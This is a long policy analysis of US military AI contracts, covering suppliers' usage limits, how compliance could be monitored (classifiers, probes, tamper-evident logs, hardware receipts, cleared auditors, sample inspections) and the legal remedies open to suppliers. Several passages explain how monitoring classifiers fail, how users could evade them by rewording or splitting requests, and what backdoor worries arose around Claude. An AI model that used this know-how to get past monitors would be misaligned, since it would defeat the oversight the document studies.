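The documents show how much the companies advise their customer. All four agreed to comment on the Department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. The agreements, including Anthropic's, refer to refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. That suspicion is reasonable, but an autonomous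 system can be a supply truck or a program that repairs software, so the phrase does not prove that Anthropic agreed to build weapons.

Later versions of the contracts added new products for the companies to deliver. The government blacked out the product descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and withheld OpenAI's entire oversight section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. Those companies may have agreed to less oversight than OpenAI, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which might contain an oversight section.

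Litigation is a slow way to check limits. These records came out more than a year after the companies signed the first agreements, and the Department and OpenAI now say some of the records were drafts released by mistake. Even a complete contract would show only what the parties had promised.

### Secrecy, speed and outdated rules

The Department has good reasons to keep some limits secret. If an enemy learned that a drone breaks off its attack whenever it detects an ambulance, the enemy would park ambulances beside its artillery. That risk justifies hiding a weapon's settings, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a clause on the surveillance of Americans, and it does not explain why cleared members of Congress should be unable to read the contracts. Suppliers can also argue that rivals would learn from their technical terms and prices, but a court or committee can protect those without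 hiding the limits. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their agreements.

The Department's other objection is delay. Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If an enemy fields a useful system a year earlier, it may kill soldiers whom a quicker American programme would have protected. But the fiscal 2026 act requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down when they set security rules for AI contractors, along with the risks the rules would reduce. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the Department will favour speed, and want Congress to check that it takes those risks seriously.

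Technical rules in a statute can also become outdated. If Congress had set a pass mark for language models in 2023, it would probably be useless now, and amending it could take another year. Section 1533 avoids this by leaving the standards to the Department, but as a result it relies on vague terms such as "governance structures". Kelly's bill is a better compromise because it would make testing compulsory and have the testing director publish the standards, which the director could presumably revise without a new law. The red lines themselves are less likely to become outdated, since a rule against compiling dossiers on Americans who have done nothing wrong, for example, does not depend on which model the analyst is using.

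## Who can see how a military AI system is used

A ban on compiling dossiers on innocent Americans does little good if an analyst can compile one unnoticed. The Department runs the networks and can keep the records, so it can see how its staff use a model if it chooses to look, but a supplier may see nothing. The best evidence on this comes from the lawsuits over Claude Gov, in which the Department did not dispute Anthropic's account, though it had strong reasons to.

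### Claude Gov after delivery

Michael's memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation warned that Claude might contain "backdoors". Anthropic replied with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated its main points as undisputed: once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot see the prompts or the monitor's risk scores, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down. In its appeal brief, Anthropic added that it cannot operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" on the deployed models. (Probes are small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.)

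Anthropic had an interest in proving that it had no control. But the Department could have examined its own networks for a backdoor, and it offered no evidence of one. The Department even relied on Ramasamy's declaration to describe how it tests new models. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the appeals court in Washington asked both sides in April whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic answered that it could do so only before.

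These facts helped Anthropic argue that it could not sabotage Claude, but also meant it could not check whether anyone was keeping to its red lines. It is unclear who on the government's side, if anyone, reads the risk scores.

In June, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, what part Claude had played in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he replied, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

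The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know the principle was obeyed if he did not know how the military had used the model. This is largely right. He may have known that Maven is designed to have an officer approve each strike, or officials may have told him that an officer approved this one. Either would be a reason to believe the principle was obeyed, but neither would verify it, since both depend on the Department's word. Even if an officer did approve the strike, Claude may still have suggested the school as a target, which Anthropic's policy allowed.

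An Anthropic executive once asked a company that supplies the Department with operational software about a particular operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, Claude's abilities or something else. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the question as a sign of hostility. A supplier that cannot see prompts has to ask people who can, and this episode will make other suppliers more reluctant to do so. Suppliers that don't ask may have to learn from the press, as Microsoft did in 2025, when a newspaper investigation revealed how an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud.

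### What OpenAI says it can verify

OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines is technically plausible. If every prompt passes through software that OpenAI runs, at least a program under OpenAI's control examines each one.

OpenAI's account of the agreement leaves it unclear whether anyone at the company would see a suspicious prompt. The account doesn't specify who receives an alert, whether that person may open the prompt that triggered it, or whom they may tell. OpenAI promises only that cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop". The alerts could go to those researchers, to a security office in the Department, or to both. If the Department received them first and decided which to pass on, OpenAI would be relying on its customer's word, much as Anthropic did.

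The answer may be in the contract's oversight section, which the government blacked out before releasing the document to The Intercept.

Secrecy would limit OpenAI's knowledge even if its researchers received every alert. A cleared researcher who reads a classified prompt generally cannot describe it to a colleague who lacks the clearance or has no need to know. So a handful of people would verify how the system is used, and most of the company, perhaps including its board, would have to trust them. Engineers who work alongside a military unit might also notice things that never appear in an alert.

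OpenAI's arrangement may well stop the Department from withholding the prompt, but many of the facts that make a use forbidden are not in the prompt.

### A table of phone locations

Suppose an analyst has a table of phone locations that the Department bought from a data broker. Each row contains a device number, latitude, longitude and time. The analyst uploads the table and asks the model to group the phones that often travel together and list where each group is overnight.

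The same request to the model could have a proper or an improper purpose. A security officer might send it to check whether soldiers' own phones reveal their patrol routes to anyone willing to pay a data broker. An intelligence unit might send it to find couriers who supply a militia abroad. But an analyst might also send it to find out who organised a protest in Chicago.

The model cannot reliably tell whether the phones belong to Americans. Coordinates in Ohio are a strong hint, but being in the United States does not by itself make someone a "U.S. person." A phone in Ohio may belong to a foreign visitor, and one in Kuwait to an American soldier. The analyst could also remove the hint by shifting all the coordinates by the same small amount, which would put Chicago in Lake Michigan but leave the groups almost exactly the same.

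The prompt also doesn't include the reason for the request unless the analyst chooses to state it, and a stated reason may be false. It doesn't show what will happen to the answer either. The analyst might delete the list after fixing a security problem, or copy it into a database that other agencies can search for years.

The analyst may not need to upload the table. They could ask the model to write a program that groups moving objects by their coordinates, then run it on another computer with the records of ten million phones. The model would receive only a routine programming request, like one a delivery company might make.

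*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, suggests that a rule against any prompts about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than one against prompts "used for offensive cyber operations", which would need a more sophisticated classifier. Similarly, a classifier could probably enforce a ban on all phone-location records, but the ban would also stop the security officer. A ban on surveillance of Americans would let the officer continue, but no classifier could enforce it from the table alone, because the table does not contain the necessary facts.

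The Department could supply some of those facts by labelling each set of records with the broker that sold it, whether it includes Americans and who authorised the search. A classifier could then block any request that used American records without an authorisation. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps its American location records separate, which suggests that such labels are feasible. But the Department would write the labels itself, and a false label would get requests past the classifier until somebody compared it with the purchase records.

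### Why most alerts would be false

A classifier will also flag prompts that break no rule. Forbidden prompts are presumably rare, so even an accurate classifier would produce far more false alarms than real ones. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose users send 30 million prompts in a month, which would be about 18 each for GenAI.mil's almost 1.7 million users. Suppose also that one prompt in 100,000 is forbidden, or 300 in total, and that the classifier catches 95% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones.

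| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prompts | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Permitted prompts | about 30,000 | about 29.97 million | almost 30 million |

The classifier finds 285 of the 300 breaches but also raises about 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours, or the full-time work of sixteen people with security clearances. Each reviewer would find a real breach about once every nine hours. People who spend weeks dismissing false alarms tend to start dismissing every alert.

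Five minutes per alert is also an optimistic estimate. To judge the request about phone locations, a reviewer would have to find out where the records came from and why the analyst wanted them grouped. If one alert in ten took an hour to check, the month's work would more than double.

Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers much more than catching more breaches. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would leave about 3,000, reduce the review to about 270 hours and make nearly 9% of the alerts real. A classifier that caught all 300 breaches would barely help, since it would find only 15 more and reviewers would still have to pick them out from the false alarms. Another AI model could also screen the alerts before any human read them. If it discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real alerts, reviewers would have fewer than 1,800 to read, about 270 of them real. However,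 this model would read the same prompts and lack the same facts, so it would probably make many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more breaches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that monitoring may still work even if the classifier misses many of them. This makes sense when the forbidden activity involves many prompts. If a classifier catches only 30% of forbidden prompts and a surveillance programme sends twenty, the chance that it misses all twenty is 0.7 to the power of twenty, or less than one in a thousand.

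That calculation assumes that misses are independent. But a wording that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again, and users may learn which wordings work. The calculation is also not reassuring when one prompt is enough to do the harm, because a single forbidden request to pick a target would have a 70% chance of getting through.

Reviewers could learn more by looking at which offices the alerts come from. If 3,000 offices used the system, each would produce ten false alarms a month on average, so an office with 290 alerts would stand out. It might be running a surveillance programme, or it might be an intelligence unit whose legitimate work on foreign phones often sets off the classifier. Comparing it with similar units would help, but eventually someone would have to look at its work.

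Secrecy is an obstacle here because the flagged prompts may be among the most sensitive in the system. A supplier's employee who opened them could learn whom a secret unit was watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that countries may also find it hard to check each other's flagged queries without leaking sensitive information. The Department therefore has a legitimate reason to restrict who opens alerts, but the same restriction would let it hide a breach.

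### Four ways to check

Much of the recent research on verifying AI use concerns treaties between rival states. Some of it applies here because the Department, like a state under inspection, controls the computers and has secrets to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists prompts and outputs among the data that inspectors might check.

But that study covers only large-scale AI and leaves out rules that someone could break with a small amount of computing. For example, inspectors might be able to confirm that 90% of a model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily all of it. The study notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A targeting cell of forty people might use so little of a data centre's capacity that methods designed to detect large violations would miss it.

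Four methods could still make breaches harder to hide.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | What the government would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone changed or deleted a recorded prompt or answer | Prompts that never entered the log | Logging on every route to the model, and a short code sent to an outsider each day |
| Proof of which model is running | The model's version and whether its safeguards were on | Whose data the user entered, and why | Suitable chips in classified data centres, and permission to release their reports |
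| Cleared third-party auditor | Where the data came from, who authorised the work and where the answer went | Programmes outside the auditor's remit | Clearances, records, interviews and a right to report |
| Sample inspections | Roughly how common breaches are | Most rare breaches | Entry at short notice and a complete list of users |

#### Tamper-evident logs

A log is a record of each prompt and answer, with the user's name and the time. An ordinary log is weak evidence because whoever runs the computer may be able to edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by storing in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. Changing even one character of an entry changes its code. If an official deleted a request about phone locations, the code stored in the next entry would no longer match the entry before it.

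The official could recalculate all the later codes without being detected, unless somebody outside the Department had a copy. So the Department would send the latest code every evening to a congressional committee or to the supplier. The code would reveal nothing about the prompts. An inspector who arrived a year later could recalculate the chain and check it against the codes the committee or supplier had kept.

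Such a log would also provide some evidence about human control of weapons. If an officer approved two hundred suggested targets in an hour, it would show an average of 18 seconds for each. It could not show what the officer was thinking, or whether other staff had studied the targets for weeks beforehand. But if Maven kept a log of each model's contribution, an investigator could find out whether Claude had suggested the school in Minab, which records Claude had read and who had approved the strike.

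A log records only what passes through it, which is its main weakness. If a unit had a second copy of the model on another computer, an intact log could still omit everything that mattered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) inside the data centre and closely monitoring every chip there. A chip might run only after receiving authorisation for a batch of prompts that the classifier had already checked. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment should keep the weights in the data centre, but the company's published account does not describe control over every chip.

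In June 2025 the study rated this kind of classifier as moderately feasible, within one or two years. The classifier's workings would stay hidden from the country under inspection, presumably so that the country could not learn to evade it. The Department might reasonably refuse to run such software on a classified network if its own security staff could not inspect it. An independent laboratory that both sides trusted could inspect the classifier instead.

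#### Proof of which model is running

A supplier may want to know whether the Department is still using the model it was given, with the safeguards the Department promised to keep. The supplier can calculate a code for the model before delivery, like the codes in the log, and compare it with the code the computer later reports for the model it has loaded. If someone has retrained the model to refuse less often, the two codes will differ.

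The computer's report is useful only if its operator cannot fake it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would produce "receipts" for the work its chips do. A receipt could help prove that a model had passed a particular evaluation, or that safeguards against certain uses, such as military use, had been in place.

Receipts could also help reveal gaps in a log. If every chip in a data centre produced them, an inspector could add them up and check that they accounted for all of the month's computing. The study calls this "compute accounting". Unexplained work would suggest that somebody had run a model outside the log. The method would not detect the analyst who had the model write a program and then ran it on an ordinary computer elsewhere.

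The Department might also find such proof useful. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted as reasonable the Department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". A receipt would show that the model in use was the one the Department had tested. But it would not expose a fault the supplier had trained into the model before delivery, because the faulty model would have the correct code.

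#### A cleared auditor

Only someone with access to people and paperwork can find the facts missing from the prompt. An auditor with a security clearance could start with the request in the log, ask for the contract with the data broker, read the legal authorisation and find out where the analyst sent the answer. This might take days for a single request, so the auditor would need the classifier's alerts or a complaint from staff to decide which requests to investigate.

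The auditor would not need to share secrets with the supplier. It could report that it had examined forty uses of location data and found two that broke the contract. The supplier could decide how to respond without learning whose phones the data came from. The auditor could send a fuller version to the congressional committees that already receive classified material.

The Department would have to let the auditor choose which records to see, because an auditor who sees only what officials select can verify little. The Department also should not be able to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. President Trump's removal of the Department's inspector general shows why the auditor needs that protection. An auditing company paid by the supplier would have a different problem, since the supplier might prefer not to hear about a breach by a valuable customer. Congress could avoid both problems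 by choosing and paying the auditor itself.

Suppliers can also obstruct auditors. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how much suppliers disclose about their models after release, examined nine suppliers' terms and judged that six restrict benchmarking, meaning tests that measure a model's performance. Cohere forbids it outright, even though it scored highest in the study for the safety information it publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their models to develop competing products, and these could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models under such a rule in July 2025.

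A government contract can replace those general terms, and should do so explicitly if it provides for an auditor. Otherwise a supplier could demand to see how the Department uses its model while keeping the auditor from testing the model itself. Repeated tests matter most when the supplier can update the system, as OpenAI can with its classifiers, because safeguards tested in March may have changed by April.

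#### Sample inspections

Inspectors cannot read every record, so they might check a random sample, which works well for finding common problems. Central Command had reportedly struck 13,000 targets in Iran by 6 April. Suppose inspectors examined a random sample of 300 of those strikes and found that an officer had properly reviewed every one. They could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the strikes, or 130, had lacked a proper review. That would be much better evidence than an official's assurance, although 130 is still a large number of strikes.

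Random sampling is a poor way to find rare breaches. In the invented example, one prompt in 100,000 was forbidden. Inspectors who read 3,000 random prompts would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the 300 breaches. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 300,000 prompts, which at five minutes each would take ten times as long as reviewing all the classifier's alerts.

Inspectors would do better to choose offices at random and examine each one thoroughly, including where it gets its data. If 500 offices used a model and five of them were running forbidden programmes, inspectors who visited 20 offices would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of the five. If they drew a new random sample of 20 every three months, the chance would rise to about 56% over a year. Those odds would worry an official who is thinking of breaking the rules, as long as the inspectors can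 recognise a breach and the office has no time to hide the evidence.

The Department would also have to give the inspectors a complete list of offices. If it kept a secret programme off the list, the inspectors could sample offices for years without ever visiting it.

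## What a supplier can do when a limit is broken

Suppose the inspectors find that an intelligence unit has run purchased phone location data through a supplier's model to track people who attended a protest in Chicago. The contract forbids this, and the Department admits it happened. The supplier can try to end the contract, suspend the service or sue, but American law makes all of these harder against the government than against a private customer.

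### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". How easily it could do so depends on terms neither side has published. Among these, Washington Technology mentions the notice OpenAI would have to give, the time the Department would have to correct the breach, and the dispute procedure. If the Department had sixty days to correct a breach, for example, the unit could finish tracking the protesters in that time and promise to stop, and OpenAI might then have no grounds to end the agreement.

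Federal contracts also differ from ordinary ones in that their standard clauses let the government leave whenever it likes but give the contractor no matching right. The contractor has to rely on the general rule that a serious breach by one side releases the other, and its case is strongest when the government has not paid. If a supplier left over surveillance and a court later decided that the breach was minor, or read the clause more narrowly than the supplier had, the supplier would be in default and might have to pay the government's extra cost of replacing the model.

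Ending the contract would also take the model away from planners and cyber defenders who had done nothing wrong. Tillipman points out that the forbidden use has already happened by the time a supplier ends the contract. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the war with Iran, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. If the Department holds its own copy of a model, ending the contract may remove its right to use the copy, but someone in the Department still has to delete it.

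### Suspending the service

A supplier that hosts its own model could suspend it within minutes, and could limit the suspension to one unit instead of the whole Department. But the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working until the disagreement is resolved.

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the supplier first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier can appeal to a board of administrative judges or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which specialises in money claims against the government. The supplier normally has to keep providing the service until the dispute is resolved.

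This rule makes sense for most purchases. An army can't have a fuel company stop deliveries over a disputed invoice, and if the company was right, it can collect the money later with interest. But a later payment to the supplier doesn't help the people whose movements the unit tracked.

The rule has been especially explicit for commercial software. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the federal government. Before rewriting its regulation in 2026, it barred licensors from suspending the government's rights on their own initiative. A company that thought an agency had broken the licence had to pursue a legal claim and keep performing the contract in the meantime.

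Many of these rules are changing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation down to provisions required by statute or "essential to sound procurement". Before formal rulemaking, agencies adopted new text through class deviations, which let them depart from the published regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA's deviation for commercial purchases took effect on 3 November 2025, and the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* replaced the rules for buying information technology. A supplier therefore has to check the clauses in its own contract as well as the published regulation. But the rewriting cannot repeal the Contract Disputes Act, and in March 2026 Tillipman still described continued performance as the usual position.

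President Trump's June directive against suppliers disabling military AI gives the Department another reason to make sure every agreement requires the supplier to keep working.

### Suing for money

Courts rarely order the government to perform a contract or to stop breaching one. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and in contract disputes Congress has mostly consented to claims for money. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot order an agency to stop using a product. Other federal courts can halt unlawful government action, but they have usually refused to let companies use that power to enforce a contract.

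Anthropic's victory in California doesn't contradict this, because the company argued that the government had violated the Constitution and federal statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic wrote that it was not trying to force the Department to do business with it.

Writing existing law into a contract gives the supplier its own grounds to sue if the government breaks that law. OpenAI could not normally go to court to defend the protesters' Fourth Amendment rights, as Washington Technology notes, but it could argue that the government had breached a promise to OpenAI.

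The supplier would then have to prove a loss. Damages are meant to put a company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the Department pays $10 million a month on time. If the unit had never tracked protesters, the supplier would have received the same $10 million, so its loss is close to zero. It might lose customers when the tracking became public, but courts tend to regard such losses as too remote or speculative to compensate.

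The two sides could agree in advance on a sum to be paid for each breach, although courts will not enforce it if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. A consequence that needs no court would probably be more useful. For instance, the contract could let the supplier block the offending unit's accounts while a security-cleared referee investigates, with everyone else keeping the service.

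### What changes under an other transaction

Suppliers have a better chance of getting such a clause in an "other transaction", the flexible type of agreement the Department used for its four prototype deals in July 2025. Tillipman notes that, according to the Department's own guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements. The parties may copy the Act's procedures but do not have to. The standard duty to keep working and the government's standard right to end the agreement at will apply only if the parties include them.

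A supplier with enough bargaining power could therefore secure a right to suspend service, which an ordinary contractor would almost never get. But if it negotiates quickly, as OpenAI did when it agreed its classified deal in a few days, it could end up with no dispute procedure. Without one, the supplier can probably still sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, but courts have decided few disputes of this kind, and the supplier would spend part of the case arguing over whether the court had jurisdiction.

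Suppliers' limits carry more weight in ordinary commercial purchases than the Department's rhetoric suggests. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where practicable. Agencies usually buy on commercial terms, so the supplier's usage policy is the starting point, and the government has to negotiate if it wants broader rights. The policy can therefore bind the government, but the supplier still has the same weak remedies if the government ignores it.

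### Suppliers behind a platform partner

A supplier that sells to the Department through another company may have no contract with the government to enforce. If a unit misused Claude inside Palantir's software, Anthropic's claim would ordinarily be against Palantir. Anthropic would have that claim only if Palantir had promised that its customers would follow the policy or had agreed to act when they did not. Palantir could reply that it had passed on the terms and that the Department had broken them.

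Palantir could sue the government if the limit were in its own contract with the government. But it sells the Department far more than access to one model, and would have little reason to sue its customer over another company's principles. Anthropic could instead stop supplying Palantir. New versions would then no longer reach the Department, but the copies already installed would remain.

The software company Avue Technologies sold subscriptions to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller and later accused the agency of breaking the user licence. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the contract appeals board could hear the case because Avue had alleged a contract with the agency. The court did not decide whether the licence was a contract that Avue could enforce against the government under the Contract Disputes Act.

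A supplier that owns a copyright can also claim money from the government for infringing it, even if the two have no contract. Bitmanagement, a German company, sold the Navy 3D graphics software through a reseller. The Navy installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers, and Bitmanagement sued in 2016 for almost $600 million, eventually winning $154,400. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the copyright because it had not used a program that tracked the number of users, which was a condition of its licence.

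A copyright claim would be harder still for an AI supplier. The Navy had made too many copies, which copyright law restricts, but an intelligence unit that tracks protesters may be using a single authorised copy for a forbidden purpose. Even if the supplier won, it would get money but no order to stop the use.

The government can also remove an indirect supplier without ending any contract the supplier has signed. According to Anthropic's brief, an agency can negotiate a change with the main contractor to drop a subcontractor, or in some cases order the change itself.

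### When the evidence is secret

The supplier's case may depend on classified records, as in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack plane, under a contract worth $4.8 billion. The companies fell badly behind schedule, and in January 1991 the Navy ended the contract for default and demanded about $1.35 billion back.

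The companies sued, arguing that the Navy was to blame for the delay because it had withheld what the government had learned about stealth in earlier secret programmes. A court would have had to examine those programmes to decide whether this was true. The government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its disclosure would endanger national security.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when secrets prevent a court from deciding a plausible defence on which liability depends, neither side can win and both stay where they were when they went to court. The Navy therefore couldn't collect its $1.35 billion, and the companies couldn't collect the $1.2 billion they said they were owed. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the Navy cancelled the plane.

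A supplier suing over the protesters could meet the same obstacle. It would have to show that the phone records covered Americans and that the unit intended to track them, and the government might argue that litigating either point would expose an intelligence programme. If the court agreed, the suit would fail and the Department would keep the list of protesters, though the supplier would not have to return the fees it had received.

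The same principle could help a supplier that acted first. If the supplier had already switched off a service it hosted, and secrets prevented a trial on whether the breach justified the shutdown, the court might leave the Department without either the service or damages. The outcome would then depend more on who possessed the model than on the merits of the case, which is a strong legal argument for a supplier to host the model itself. But this is an extrapolation from a dispute about aircraft, and the government would have other ways to respond.

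Many disputes would also never reach this point. A court can decide what an unclassified clause means without learning how anyone used the model, and judges can sometimes hear classified evidence in closed sessions with lawyers who hold security clearances. The parties could reduce the risk further by naming a cleared arbitrator in the contract.

### What the government can do in return

Standard contracts let the government terminate for its own convenience, without accusing the contractor of anything. The law firm King & Spalding lists several less drastic ways to stop work, such as ordering a temporary pause, cutting off funding or declining to renew.

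When the government cancels an order, it must pay for the work done. In a case that LaChance summarised for PubK, a procurement news service, the Air Force cancelled an order for parts that a company called ATECH had already finished. The Air Force refused to pay, but a board awarded ATECH the full price because the work was complete. If ATECH had finished only half, it would have been owed about half the price and some of its costs, but not the profit it expected on the rest.

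A supplier that complains about a breach therefore risks losing the contract and being paid only for the work it has already done. The government may not end a contract in bad faith, but contractors can rarely prove that it has. The threat of termination is more credible now that the Department can turn to the eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May (DefenseScoop, 2026).

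If no substitute is good enough, the government may try to compel the supplier to stay. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers can be imprisoned for up to a year. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

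The act is easier to apply to steel than to AI. If the Department orders armour plate, it is clear what the mill must deliver, but it is less clear whether the Department could order Claude without Anthropic's usage policy. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the company does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, since it has never offered a model without one, and that a model retrained to drop its refusals would be a new product. The government could answer that terms of sale concern price and delivery, and that it wants the existing model. Courts also tend to defer to the president on defence needs. The supplier's position would be weakest if it had already delivered the model and the Department only wanted to keep using it.

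### Giving up the remedy in advance

Google's classified agreement of April 2026 appears to give the company less power to respond to a breach than OpenAI claims to have. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed that the agreement permits "all lawful use". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a passage stating that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Another passage, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

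Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Information, which first reported the deal and is the source for both Axios and eWeek. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who says he spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, publicly described the same term and said that Google "can't veto usage". Turner is a critic and may have relied partly on The Information's report, but he works for the company. Neither side has published the full contract.

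The wording about surveillance would be hard to enforce because "should not be used" is closer to advice than to a promise. Turner called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the Department used Gemini to track the protesters, Google could complain that this was not the intended use, but the Department could answer that it never agreed not to do this. Google also could not rely on a filter to stop the unit if the government may ask for the filter's removal. A supplier without a veto might still have the right to end the agreement, depending on terms that remain secret.

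GSA tried to write something similar into contracts across the government. The March draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. It would have overridden the supplier's own terms and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain its model. A supplier that discovered surveillance it considered unacceptable but lawful could not have claimed a breach or withdrawn the licence.

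The draft also limited what the supplier could find out. Its "eyes off" rule restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to run the system or respond to incidents, and the government would see a log of each access. An employee who opened prompts to check for surveillance might have broken the contract.

After companies objected, GSA scaled back its demands. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June version that dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. That version limited agencies to the work described in each contract and to the model's commercially available features. It also required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract over the model's alleged bias.

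The final clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. It generally takes precedence over conflicting usage policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. Will adds that a supplier must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. Firms handling hosting, security or support may see government data only as far as the contract requires, also according to Will.

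The clause does not automatically govern the Department's own agreements. But GSA planned to add it in November to its main schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies order from. Agencies that buy this way are bound by the terms GSA negotiated and have little authority to change them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest example of a supplier acting on a military customer's breach involves the Israeli armed forces. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had used the system since 2022, in its own segregated area of Azure. The unit intercepted millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and by July 2025 it held about 11,500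 terabytes of Israeli military data, much of it in the Netherlands.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. After earlier reports and staff protests, the company investigated its work for the Israeli military and announced in May that it had found no evidence of a breach. On 15 August it opened a new review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it, with help from technical consultants.

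The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. They did not listen to the calls or open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises customers that their content is private. The records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the records supported parts of The Guardian's account. He credited the newspaper with information the company could not have obtained itself.

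Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. The ministry kept its other services, and Smith said the decision would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region.

So a supplier can withdraw one service from one unit without a court's permission and without reading classified files. Microsoft did so seven weeks after publication, but the system had been running for about three years, and Microsoft's earlier investigation had missed the breach. The suspension also didn't destroy the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

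Microsoft also had advantages that a supplier to the US Department of Defense may lack. It ran the computers, had a direct contract on its own terms, and its customer was a foreign government, which could not invoke the Defense Production Act. A company supplying an American unit might have had to keep the storage running while it filed a claim.

### Who can act under each arrangement

The table assumes that the contract contains the limit and that the parties have not agreed on special remedies.

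| Arrangement | Who can terminate | Who can suspend | Who can sue | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government runs a delivered model | The Department, usually at will; the supplier after a serious breach, at its own risk | The Department; the supplier can only withhold updates and new models | The supplier, normally for money, if secrets do not prevent a trial | The Department; the supplier only if the contract gives it access |
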